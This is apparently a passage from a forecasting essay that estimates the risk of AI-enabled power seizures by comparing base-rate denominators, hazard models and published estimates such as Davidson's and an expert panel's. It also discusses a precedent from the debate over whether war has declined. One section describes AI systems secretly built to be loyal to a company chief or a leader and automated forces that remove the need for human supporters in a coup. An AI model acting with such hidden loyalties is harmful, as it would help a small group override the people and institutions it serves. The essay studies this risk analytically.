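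MacAskill and Moorhouse give some support to this view by describing how the leaders in a very fast race could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. If growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger. Hadshar also expects significant capability gaps between AI developers, even without a massive intelligence explosion.

But there is unlikely to be only one threshold that matters for power. AI might be able to replace censors and clerks several years before it can replace infantry, and each step could create a separate opportunity to seize power. Several governments and companies might also reach the same threshold within months of each other. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for any one group to gain a large lead. Three independent opportunities with a 10% risk each give a total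 risk of 27%, so someone who adopts the threshold view has to justify counting only one.

Under a threshold view, slowing AI development would delay a seizure without making it less likely, unless the extra time goes into better defences. If the risk instead grows with calendar time, a longer period is more dangerous. A forecaster who believes that a slower pace would be much safer therefore holds neither view in its pure form. That belief fits better with a view in which openings for a seizure appear quickly and institutions take time to close them.

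### A hazard that rises and falls

All the calculations so far spread the risk evenly over the period. It is more likely to build up as AI takes over military and administrative work, and to decline if audits, laws and rival systems catch up. For a changing hazard, one adds up the hazards of the separate years and puts the total into the usual formula:

P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

Suppose the hazard of a power seizure is 0.1% in the first year, then 0.5%, 3%, 2% and 0.4%. The total is 6%, which gives a 5.8% probability of a seizure over the five years. Extrapolating from the first year alone would give 0.5%, and from the third year alone 14%.

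The order of the years doesn't affect the probability for the whole period, but it matters a great deal for a forecast that covers only part of the period. In this example, the combined risk is 0.6% for the first two years and 4.9% for the next two. Two initial years without a power seizure would therefore be almost no evidence that the later years are safe.

Forecasters don't know whether the hazard will fall at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though they include disasters other than seizures of power. Their discussion of AI-enabled regimes also suggests that an early seizure could become very hard to reverse. In that case, a later fall in the hazard would benefit only countries that had avoided a seizure until then.

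#### How long will it last?

If the hazard is small, using the average length of the period is a good way to handle uncertainty about its length. Suppose the period is equally likely to last two years or ten. At a hazard of 3.5% a year, the probabilities of a seizure are 7% and 30%, which average 18%. Using the average length of six years gives 19%. At ten times the hazard, the average probability is 74%, but using six years overstates it at 88%, because the extra years of a long period add little once a seizure is already likely.

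The harder problem is that a transition's length and speed are connected. It might be short because so much happens each year. Suppose it contains a hundred years of progress whether it lasts two years or ten, and the risk before the transition was 0.1% a year.

| Denominator | Two-year period | Ten-year period |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Years of progress | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Counting by calendar years makes the faster transition look five times safer, which few people who worry about AI would accept, while counting by progress makes the speed irrelevant. If plotters speed up with the technology and defenders do not, the shorter period is more dangerous. A forecaster who takes a length from one source and a speed from another should therefore check that both belong to the same scenario. Five years at the historical pace and five years at ten times that pace are different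 scenarios, and a forecast needs a probability for each.

### Mixing several denominators

When no denominator is clearly best, a forecaster can take a weighted average across them after converting each rate into a probability of the same event in the same place over the same period. The conversion is necessary because, as Barnett warned, rates with different denominators have no sensible average. Each weight is how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the assumption behind that denominator is right.

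We can use illustrative inputs to estimate the chance that somebody seizes power in one stable country at the forefront of AI during five years of transformative AI.

| Assumption | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk follows calendar time (0.1% a year) | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Risk follows progress (ten years' worth a year) | 4.9% | 30% | 1.46 points |
| The period is a single chance | 10% | 20% | 2.00 points |
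| Mixture | | 100% | 3.7% |

The single chance contributes more than half of the total with a fifth of the weight, while calendar time contributes only 7% with half the weight. Reducing the single chance from 10% to 1%, the figure per state in the artillery example, would cut the mixture to 1.9%, but reducing the calendar figure from 0.5% to 0.3% would hardly change it. Most of the effort is therefore best spent on the highest estimate in a mixture, even if its weight is low.

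The three rows are rival accounts of how the world works, and if exactly one is true, the ordinary weighted average follows from the rules of probability. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which can be a good way to combine several people's opinions. It multiplies the numbers instead of adding them, so one high estimate has less influence. With these weights, it comes to 1.8%.

The weights should change slowly as evidence comes in. If the five years passed without a seizure, the weight on calendar time would rise only from 50% to 52%, because a quiet period was likely under all three accounts. Other evidence is more useful, such as whether armies are adopting AI at their usual speed, or whether attempts become more common after a sudden advance.

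Ordinary coups might follow calendar time while AI-enabled seizures follow progress. A forecaster who thinks both risks exist should add their hazards instead of averaging them, as with a hazard that only partly speeds up. If the risks over the period are 0.5% and 4.9%, the combined risk is 5.4%, whereas any weighted average would be below 4.9%.

### If a seizure no longer needs supporters

Hadshar, like Forethought, expects AI to let a small group seize power without many willing helpers. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that dictators with a totally loyal automated army and police force would no longer need their supporters either.

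If so, everyone who ever attempted a coup worked under a constraint that will no longer exist, and one could argue that no past denominator applies. The objection is a serious one, and changing from country-years to attempts or rulers does not answer it. But it applies to only part of a historical rate. The hazard can be split into three factors:

hazard = a × c × w

The yearly hazard of a successful power seizure is a × c × w, where a is how often per year someone in a suitable position would try to seize power if supporters were no obstacle, c is the chance that enough people cooperate, and w is the chance of overcoming everything else that could stop the attempt. Suppose a is 4% a year, c is 5% and w is 50%, which gives a hazard of 0.1% a year. If AI raises c to 100%, the hazard becomes 2% a year, and the five-year risk rises from 0.5% to 9.5%.

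Another set of numbers fits the past equally well. If a is 0.4% and c is 50%, the old hazard is again 0.1%, but removing the need for supporters only doubles it. The two cases differ in how often a lack of supporters has prevented a seizure, which is almost impossible to find out because the datasets leave out most abandoned plots.

The objection applies least to the motive, a, because AI does not obviously change how many people in high office want more power than the rules allow. Attempts to evade term limits occur about 3 times per 100 country-years, which gives a rough idea of how common the motive is. This rate understates ambition because it leaves out presidents such as Rawlings, but it is probably too high for the oldest democracies.

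Some of w still applies as well. Attempts also fail because of rival factions, foreign governments and incompetence. AI doesn't automatically remove any of these, and rivals may have AI of their own.

The old value of c no longer applies, but the new value is not obviously 100%, because it depends on whom the AI systems obey. Hadshar describes a company chief who secretly builds personal loyalty into systems that the government later buys, and a head of state who openly has military AI trained to be loyal to the leader rather than the constitution. Developers could also build systems that refuse illegal orders, and a plotter might find these systems harder to win over than human officers. Historical rates don't inform this factor, so it has to be estimated from evidence about how companies and governments train, test and control the systems.

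A few past coups resemble the new conditions more than the objection implies. Hadshar points out that some succeeded with very few soldiers, occasionally a single battalion, because the plotters controlled what people heard and the rest of the army assumed they had already won. These plotters needed others to stay passive more than they needed active help. Such coups are a reasonable guide to the early part of the AI period, when a small automated force might be enough if everyone else believed resistance was pointless.

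Some of these denominators become less informative than others. A success rate per attempt loses the most value, because it depends directly on whether others joined in. A rate per ruling coalition loses its meaning if the ruler no longer needs a coalition. A rate per country-year still gives some idea of how often ambitious people reach positions from which they might act. Technological transitions remain more useful in principle, because some past cases, such as artillery, changed how many supporters a ruler needed, but there are very few such cases.

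Even if AI removes an obstacle to seizing power, the old rate is a minimum only if AI helps plotters more than it helps the people watching them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that better surveillance could also expose a group planning a coup. A government that caught most plots early would lower w while c was rising.

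## Measuring how much of a disagreement comes from the unit

Two estimates of the risk of a power seizure can differ because the forecasters chose different denominators. They can also differ because one is about the United States and the other about any country, or because one covers eight years and the other thirty. To isolate the effect of the denominator, one has to remove the other differences first:

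1. Restate both estimates for the same event, place and period, and under the same assumptions about AI progress.
2. Convert both to one kind of exposure.
3. See what gap remains.
4. Starting from one estimate, replace its inputs one at a time with the inputs behind the other, and record how far the result moves each time.

The assumptions about AI progress are easy to overlook. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Anyone who compared the two figures without their conditions would wrongly see a fivefold disagreement.

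### Three estimates for the next eight years

The same questions arise with three estimates of the chance of a successful seizure of power in the United States within eight years.

| Past cases | Denominator | Chance within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| United States since 1789 | 237 years | 3.3% |
| United States since 1789 | Three transitions, with one more expected | 20% |
| All countries | 10,764 country-years | 25% |

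The 3.3% and the 20% come from the same American record but differ sixfold. Converting them to one kind of exposure requires an exchange rate between years and transitions. At the historical pace of one transition every 79 years, eight years contain about a tenth of one. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule then gives

- in years: 8 / (237 + 8) = 3.3%
- in transitions: 0.101 / (3 + 0.101) = 3.3%

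The gap has disappeared, because it came entirely from the number of transitions expected in the next eight years. More research on American history would do little to settle that number, but evidence about the pace of AI could. For example, if seizures happen only during transitions and each transition carries a 20% risk, the overall risk is 3.3% when the next transition has a 16% chance of arriving within eight years, and higher when that chance is higher.

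The 3.3% and 25% figures are both based on country-years, so the nearly eightfold gap between them comes from the choice of cases. The 25% comes from treating the United States as an average member of the panel that Baker and colleagues use, where 3.5% of country-years had a successful coup. Counting in months or in rulers' years would not change the gap.

The 20% and 25% estimates are close because two large differences nearly cancel out. Switching the unit from transitions to years lowers the 20% to 3.3%, and replacing the American record with the record of all countries then raises it to 25%. The same comparison is therefore worth running even on estimates that agree.

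### Why the order of the changes matters

When two inputs differ, the effect of changing one can depend on whether the other has already changed. Suppose Ana counts years and starts from a first-trial probability of 10%, while Ben counts transitions and starts from 50%. Davidson's formula for semi-informative priors gives these eight-year risks, again with one transition ahead:

| Denominator | First-trial probability of 10% | First-trial probability of 50% |
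|---|---|---|
| 237 years | 3.1% (Ana) | 3.3% |
| Three transitions | 7.7% | 20% (Ben) |

Ben's estimate is 6.35 times Ana's. If Ana first switches her unit from years to transitions, her estimate rises by a factor of 2.44, and adopting Ben's first-trial probability then raises it by another factor of 2.6. If she adopts his first-trial probability first, her estimate barely changes, because 237 years without a seizure outweigh that probability. Switching to transitions then multiplies her estimate by 6.15.

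Because these changes multiply, their logarithms add up. The unit's share of the gap is therefore

- ln 2.44 / ln 6.35 = 48% if Ana changes the unit first
- ln 6.15 / ln 6.35 = 98% if she changes it last.

Neither order is more correct than the other, so a Shapley decomposition averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Here it attributes 73% of the gap to the unit and 27% to the first-trial probability. The shares always add up to the whole gap, and an input that never affects the result gets a share of zero.

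With more inputs, the range across orders can become very wide. Suppose Ben also starts the record in 1945 and counts one transition since then. The four combinations with the later start are:

| Denominator | First-trial probability of 10% | First-trial probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 81 years | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| One transition | 9.1% | 33% (Ben) |

The gap between Ana's 3.1% and Ben's 33% is now more than tenfold, and the three inputs can be changed in six different orders. The unit's share is only 5% if Ana changes the start year first and the unit second, but 77% if she changes the first-trial probability first and the unit second, so reporting only one order could make the unit look either trivial or decisive. Averaged over all six orders, the shares are 45% for the unit, 29% for the start year and 26% for the first-trial probability.

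Order matters less when an estimate is a simple product, such as an expected number of events (a rate multiplied by an exposure). For high risks, comparing expected numbers of events is therefore better than comparing probabilities, which level off near 100%.

Even the average depends on the scale. In the first example, measuring the gap in percentage points instead of ratios lowers the unit's share from 73% to 63%. A published share should therefore be reported with the scale, the inputs and the range across orders.

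The average is useful for describing a disagreement that nobody has begun to resolve. Once the forecasters agree on one input, they should recalculate the gap instead of averaging. For example, if Ana and Ben settle on 10% for the first-trial probability, their remaining gap is between 3.1% and 7.7%, and all of it comes from the unit.

### Whether war has declined

Scholars of war have had a prominent dispute of this kind. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that war and other violence have declined, partly on the grounds that war now kills a smaller share of the world's population. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought that share was the wrong measure of how prone countries are to war.

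The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* summarizes Braumoeller's research at Ohio State University. He counted uses of force between states, such as missile strikes and armed skirmishes, and found that their number was fairly steady through the First World War and then rose. But the number of countries had also grown, which created more opportunities for conflict, so he divided the uses of force by the number of pairs of countries that could have fought each other.

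Dividing by every possible pair overcorrects for growth in the number of countries, because pairs multiply much faster than countries. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. If the number of countries and the number of conflicts both rise fourfold, the rate per country stays the same but the rate per pair falls by 75%. Most of the added pairs are like Bolivia and Botswana, which have no reason to fight and little ability to reach each other. The Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* explains that Braumoeller kept only "politically relevant" pairs, judged mostly by military power and geography. With that denominator, he found essentially no change in the use of force over 200 years.

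| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| War deaths per person | Down |
| Uses of force | Steady, then up after the First World War |
| Uses of force per politically relevant pair | No clear trend |

The last two rows have the same numerator, so the denominator alone accounts for the difference between an increase and no change. The comparison with Pinker is harder to interpret because the numerators also differ, with one counting deaths and the other uses of force. As with Ana and Ben, the share attributed to each change might depend on whether one replaces the numerator or the denominator first.

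Pinker (2012), in *Author's Reply to Review of Histories of Violence*, defended the rate per person against another critic who had called it a statistical artefact. He argued that a larger population contains more potential murderers, despots and conquerors, so if the number of victims stays the same, something must have made people safer. He added that war deaths since 1945 have also fallen in absolute numbers, a decline that does not depend on the choice of denominator.

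The argument works less well for wars than for murder, because one person can commit a murder alone, while a country whose population doubles still has one government that decides whether to fight. Deaths per person remain the right measure of an individual's risk of dying in a war, but Braumoeller's denominator is better for measuring how readily states use force when they have the opportunity.

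However, counting only politically relevant pairs of states can understate a decline in war. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller explains that many smaller, weaker states have replaced a few large ones, so countries have fewer opportunities to fight each other. But if some states are weak because they stopped expecting war and cut their armies, growing peacefulness would remove pairs from the denominator and keep the rate from falling as far.

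Braumoeller's later work found more change than the flat line suggests. His book *Only the Dead*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), reports that, leaving aside the world wars, the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, at the end of the Cold War.

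In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, the political scientist Reiter (2020) judged the book *Only the Dead* the definitive test of whether war between states declined from 1816 to the early 2000s. He also noted that the answer depends on whether one counts wars per decade or wars per country per decade. But he thought Pinker might yet prove right, because the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that run in 2022.

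Agreeing on a denominator would not have settled the whole disagreement, because the long peace since 1945 is weak evidence of a decline in war. Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars (wars on the scale of the world wars) per century over five centuries, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 24% (0.98⁷⁰). Braumoeller said it would take about 150 years without a systemic war to provide strong evidence of a decline, since the chance of a gap that long is 5%.

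### Published estimates of AI-enabled seizures

Nobody can do the same for the best-known estimates of AI-enabled coups, because those estimates were not calculated from a denominator.

In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%. He called the number "very made up" and gave no time limit. He thought it likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would go as far as secretly making AI systems loyal to themselves, or that such a plan would work. He suggested a probability of about 40% for each of two uncertain steps.

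Two such steps multiply to 16%, not 10%. Davidson also said the figure might need to be higher, because a coup could come from an AI company or from the government and the two risks add up. Two independent routes at 10% each give a total of 19%, and two at 16% give 29%. His reasoning is therefore compatible with any figure from 10% to 29%, and none of that range comes from the choice of unit of analysis.

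Davidson also gave a figure with a time limit, in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reproduces. He guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was about 10%, and said that existing political trends without AI would give about 2%. The original episode page, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, lists risk estimates for 5 and 30 years, but Davidson gave no number when the interviewer asked about five years. He said he could not rule out a coup that soon, because AI might automate AI research within three years and a small group might control superintelligent AI a year later.

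If the risk were constant, Davidson's 10% over 30 years would be 0.35% a year (−ln 0.9 / 30), about a tenth of the rate of successful coups across all countries. Over eight years, it would be 2.8%. The American record gives similar figures, 3.3% over eight years and 11% over 30 (30 / 268 by Laplace's rule), but this is a coincidence, because the 11% uses no information about AI, while most of Davidson's 10% comes from AI. The 11% should be compared with his 2% for existing trends, which is less than a fifth as high.

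Davidson also doesn't expect the risk to be constant. He thinks the world will pass through a dangerous period and could then become safer than it is today, if AI systems throughout the government and the army help maintain a balance of power. If the 10% includes the 2% from existing trends, and all the additional risk falls within one eight-year stretch, the risk in that stretch would be about 9%, three times the 2.8%. His estimate is therefore closer to a risk for one transition than to a rate per year, even though he stated it for a period of years.

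#### An expert panel on democratic breakdown

In its survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. China and Russia already were. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight, which include the United States, would join them, and a 5% chance that three or more would.

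Comparing this with Davidson's estimate requires a figure for one country. If all eight have the same independent risk p, the chance that at least two become authoritarian is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷

This equals 25% when p is about 12%. The same p gives a 6% chance of three or more, close to the experts' 5%. If we don't assume independence, the two forecasts imply only that the average risk per country is between 7% and 19%. The risk for the United States could lie outside that range, because the eight countries probably do not face equal risks.

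At a constant hazard, a 12% risk over the roughly 14.5 years to the end of 2040 is 0.9% a year, or about 7% over eight years. All the estimates can then go into one table.

| Estimate | As stated | Over eight years, if constant | Calculated from past frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, existing trends | 2% in 30 years | 0.5% | No |
| Davidson, AI-enabled coup | 10% in 30 years | 2.8% | No |
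| American record, in years | 3.3% in eight years | 3.3% | Yes |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 25% for two of eight countries by 2040 | about 7% | No, expert judgement |
| All-country coup rate | 3.5% a year | 25% | Yes |

The panel's 7% is two and a half times Davidson's 2.8%, but the panel was told to assume rapid AI progress and Davidson was not. Suppose rapid progress has a 50% chance, and without it the 30-year risk stays at Davidson's 2%. The 30-year risk with rapid progress must then be 18% to give his overall figure of 10%, and 18% over 30 years is equivalent to 5.2% over eight. Comparing the panel's 7% with 5.2% instead of 2.8% removes about two thirds of the gap, measured in logarithms as before.

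The difference in how the event is defined could easily account for the rest of the disagreement. A democracy can become authoritarian on an index through years of small changes, without a coup or any help from AI, so the panel's event is broader than Davidson's. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression, which is again an argument about mechanisms rather than past frequencies.

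#### What a unit cannot explain

Davidson started from a view of what AI companies and presidents could do and arrived at 10%. That estimate can be restated as 0.35% a year for 30 years, 10% for one transition, or about 1% for each of ten people who might attempt a coup, but these conversions don't explain where it came from. If another forecaster used a base rate per country-year and got 1%, the unit would not account for the tenfold gap, because Davidson did not get 10% by using a different unit.

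Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups also argues from mechanisms and uses history as support. In the AXRP interview, Davidson observed that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but that elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary had removed checks on their power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also says that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and it calls the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning" but gives no number. These works use history to check plausibility. The forum study of reference classes did calculate probabilities from past frequencies, but for takeover by AI systems.

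No published study appears to have measured how much of the disagreement about AI-enabled power seizure comes from the unit of analysis. The nearest precedent is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. It looked for the sources of their disagreement but did not compare denominators.

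A study of the unit's effect would have to ask each forecaster for a final probability and for the event, past cases, denominator and expected future exposure behind it. It would also have to ask what probability they would give using another forecaster's denominator. If two forecasters differ on three inputs, a full decomposition takes eight estimates, one for each combination of inputs, and their published forecasts supply only two.
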